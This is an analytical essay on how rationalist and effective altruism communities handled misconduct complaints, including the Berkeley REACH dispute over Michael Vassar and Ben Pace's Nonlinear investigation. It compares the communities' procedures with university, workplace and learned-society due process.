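The Berkeley REACH, a community centre that opened in 2018, faced its first difficult case before it had a procedure for handling one. That June, its organiser asked Michael Vassar to stay away after someone publicly accused him on Twitter and others sent her confidential reports. She thought the accusation and the reports together warranted an investigation, but she had no experience running one. People were still disputing Vassar's influence in 2021.

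Benjamin Hoffman, a friend of Vassar's, stopped donating to the centre that autumn. He wrote in *Why I am no longer supporting REACH* that the centre had told neither of them what the accusation was. He thought the owner of a home can exclude people without explanation, but a community space needs standards that its users can understand. He had asked in September whether there was any progress, and a month later he had still not received an answer.

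In the comments, the organiser apologised for the delay and described several personal crises. She had mistakenly thought Vassar had left town. She said that she had never used the word "ban", and that he had lost interest in coming when she refused to reveal confidential reports without the consent of the people who made them. A reader from outside the United States replied that asking someone to stay away for months is a ban whatever one calls it, and that failing to start a process in that time was "REALLY BAD".

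The organiser was trying to create a panel during those months. Berkeley REACH's *REACH Panel Nomination Form* (2018) accepted public nominations until 7 September. The centre had held a second round of nominations because it had not advertised the first widely enough, and stakeholders then voted on the candidates. Someone who attended a planning meeting said the panel would have ten members, with three or four assigned to each case. Each side would probably choose one member it trusted.

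One reader thought ten people were far too many. The planners wanted spare members because they expected the work to exhaust people. A large pool also makes it easier to find members without conflicts of interest. If each member has a 60% chance of a disqualifying tie, the invented figure from the grant reviewer example, and ties are independent, a pool of ten has an 83% chance of containing at least three people who can serve, compared with 18% for a pool of four.

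Letting each side choose a panel member makes it more likely that both will accept the result. But the two chosen members may act as advocates, which leaves the decision to the remaining member. The panel also had no power outside the centre. The case that prompted its creation had to wait because the panel first heard a more urgent complaint about someone else, which took longer than expected.

### Nonlinear

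Pace's concern about the visitors from Nonlinear led to the community's best-known private investigation. Woods and her partner, Emerson Spartz, had founded Nonlinear and ran it with his brother Drew. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had granted it $599,000 in the first half of 2022.

Pace interviewed 10 to 15 people and published his findings in September 2023. He focused on two former employees, whom he called Alice and Chloe. They said they had lived with the founders in a series of rented homes abroad, where they often knew nobody else. They also said the founders had advised them against spending time with "low value people", including their families. Their cash pay was about $1,000 a month on top of living expenses. Alice had €700 in her account when she quit. Chloe said she had driven without a licence for one to two months to run errands. Both feared retaliation if they spoke.

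The founders disputed much of this. For example, Alice said nobody would fetch her vegan food when she had Covid-19, while Nonlinear said someone bought her some and there was more in the house. Pace thought the pattern held even if he had some details wrong. He considered it unacceptable that the founders had, in his view, intimidated people into silence.

Nonlinear announced within days that it disputed 85 claims, and published a long reply in December. It described Pace's post as well intentioned but based mostly on complaints from two of Nonlinear's 21 employees, who had wanted more money and felt isolated. It accused one of them, whom it had reason to discredit, of a history of false accusations against employers and others.

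The significance of two complaints depends on which employees are counted. If 10% of people at an ordinary organisation would have a story this bad, the chance of finding at least two among 21 employees is 64%. But Pace counted only two employees who had worked in person with the founders, and both complained. The chance of that would be 1% if their experiences were independent. The true figure is higher because they lived in the same house and talked to each other. Still, the smaller count is the relevant one for anyone thinking of moving in with the founders.

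#### The time to respond

According to Pace's *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* (2023), he finished a first draft on 15 June and received the former employees' written consent on 30 August. He then sent the founders a long list of concerns, spoke with them for about three hours and published a week after receiving the consent. Woods had talked with him for 30 to 40 minutes in March, but the founders had at most a week to answer the case he was about to publish. The three-hour call made up about 1% of the roughly 320 hours Pace had spent on the investigation.

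The founders asked for more time to collect evidence, and Emerson Spartz threatened to sue, but Pace didn't wait. He had feared they would attack the former employees' characters before anyone had heard the accusations. The fear was reasonable, but he could have reduced the problem by asking for consent to share specific claims earlier in the summer. He had also agreed to pay the two women $5,000 each from his own money after publication. He meant this as compensation for dozens of hours of painful work, but critics could see it as a reward for accusing someone.

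Pace told readers at the top of the post that he had searched for negative information and that the post was not a balanced picture. He advised them to imagine the worst credible material such a search would find about an ordinary organisation, and to change their minds only if his was worse. This is good advice but hard to follow, because few readers know what a 320-hour search would find about their own employer.

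The blogger TracingWoodgrains argued in *Effective Aspersions* (2023) that some of the allegations were exaggerated or even fabricated, and that the community had severely wronged the founders. He also thought the founders had made a serious mistake by taking three months to reply in full. A commenter defended Pace against the threat to sue, pointing out that successful libel suits had involved much more extreme falsehoods, such as Alex Jones's claim that the Sandy Hook school shooting was fake. Another, writing under Pace's post, blamed the community as well as the founders. In this commenter's view, the community encourages people to live and work together without clear boundaries, then condemns them personally when this goes wrong.

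The case only partly supports mingyuan's claim that such disputes are rarely about facts. The two sides fought over pay, food and the wording of conversations, and both produced messages as evidence. But much of Nonlinear's defence rested on whether one accuser was an honest person, as mingyuan would have predicted.

### The alert about Ziz

In early 2023 a LessWrong member posted a link to *A community alert about Ziz*, a public warning about Ziz LaSota and the people around her. By then the Zajkos were dead and Curtis Lind had survived a first attack. Lind and the Border Patrol agent David Maland died almost two years after the alert.

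Even an accurate alert on a rationalist forum can help only people who see it and can act on it. It could protect rationalists, who would know not to join the group or give its members a room. But Lind already knew the danger better than any reader did, and Maland had no reason to follow the forum.

The comments also show the harm in attaching names to a suspicion. One reader was surprised to see Daniel Blank mentioned in connection with a killing. The reader remembered him as sensitive and caring, and guessed that LaSota's methods might have changed him. Prosecutors have since charged Blank with lesser offences, but not with any killing.

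### Workplaces, universities and a learned society

Formal procedures offer a standard for judging these cases. In *Social Movement Lawyering and Due Process Values* (2025), the lawyer Susan Carle describes a "due process floor", a minimum that even a justified campaign should respect, and discusses two American universities that failed to meet it. The minimum normally includes telling the accused the charge, showing them the evidence and letting them answer before an unbiased judge.

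The table compares three of the community's procedures with two formal ones. The university row follows federal rules from 2020 on sexual harassment, and the workplace row follows the code of Acas, the British public body that advises on employment disputes.

| Procedure | Notice and time to answer | Evidence | Appeal or review | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFAR's council, 2018 | The report repeated Dill's account of himself | Left out of the report to CFAR's leaders | CFAR reopened the case after the public posts | Three volunteers, one of them an employee of CFAR, where Dill had friends |
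| REACH, 2018 | A request to stay away, without the confidential details | Shared only if the reporters agreed | No hearing after several months | Planned panel, probably with one member chosen by each side |
| Pace's investigation, 2023 | At most a week before publication | A list of concerns, with most sources anonymous | A public reply afterwards | Pace investigated, judged and published |
| American university, 2020 rules | Written notice, and at least ten days to answer the evidence | Both sides may inspect it | Yes, including for bias | Someone other than the investigator |
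| British workplace, Acas code | Written notice and reasonable time to prepare | Normally copies of written evidence | Yes, if possible to a manager not involved before | Different people investigate and decide where practicable |

Formal procedures do not guarantee a fair result. *Due Process*, a guide from the students' rights campaign group FIRE, warns that social pressure and a university's own interests can sway its judges. Most private employers in the United States can dismiss someone without a hearing, so a worker at a small company may have no more protection than a guest at REACH had.

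A learned society is a closer comparison, because its members also know one another and work for different employers. In June 2018, the same month REACH asked Vassar to stay away, the International Society for Bayesian Analysis (2018) told its members that it had expelled three people for misconduct. After several reports, the society had commissioned three investigations from outsiders, who have no friends in the group to protect. A task team then gave the board a summary that hid the identities of reporters and witnesses, so the board could vote on the findings without exposing them.

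The society could expel people because it had a list of members and controlled its own conferences. It also needed money for investigators. At an assumed $150 an hour, the 320 hours Pace spent investigating would have cost $48,000. REACH's organiser lacked the funds to work there full time. Pace guessed that keeping an investigator would be worthwhile for Lightcone only if someone paid about $800,000 a year.

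### Who can exclude people in 2025 and 2026

The local host of a meetup decides who may attend. Crossman, who takes the complaints that hosts can't settle, can leave a host off the public list but can't stop them from holding a gathering. His predecessor, mingyuan, said community conflicts were more than half of her reason for resigning. Crossman considers them one of the three most likely reasons he would leave too.

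He has learned to save time by deciding early which complaints need a full investigation. He thinks a panel can work if it has a clear scope and whoever decides who can attend has agreed to follow its advice. A panel formed in the middle of a quarrel has neither a clear scope nor that agreement.

Lightcone can refuse anyone entry to Lighthaven, and it refused The New York Times a tour. Organisers who book the venue also choose their own guests. Little is publicly known about how Lightcone weighs complaints about visitors. After the Nonlinear case, Pace told readers not to assume that there was "a lifeguard on duty", and said he had no plans to investigate anyone again.

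LessWrong explains some of its bans in public. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), its moderators explained at length why they were banning a long-time user. They worried about a culture of sneering, but also about professional circles where criticising a colleague is frowned upon and disputes stay private. A ban for conduct on a website is much easier to justify publicly than one for sexual conduct in private, because readers can check most of the evidence themselves.

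The Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team takes complaints from the wider movement. Its managers can advise on decisions such as who attends a conference or gets support for running a group. Pace compared the team to an "institutionalized whisper network" that hears many secrets but rarely acts on them through a procedure others can inspect. Four of his interviewees spoke only on condition that he not share their information with the team, and some feared for their funding. A manager replied in the discussion of *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* that "we aren't the EA police", but denied that the team rarely used what it knew.

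The team lets people who complain choose how much it may reveal. Mazzola, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, thought it respected those wishes so often that anonymity had become the default in practice, and found it striking that in one case nobody would let the accused man learn the details. The team has also declined to promise that it will never act against someone who comes to it, because in many cases both sides have complaints and it doesn't want to favour whoever writes first.

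Another member thought, in *jsevillamol's Shortform*, that the team was most useful when it advised local organisers or kept unsuitable ones from getting support. jsevillamol proposed turning the team into an ordinary human resources department and hiring the organisers who now live on grants. The organisers would then have an employer with a defined duty to hear both sides, but it would still have no authority over the people they meet at parties and in group houses.
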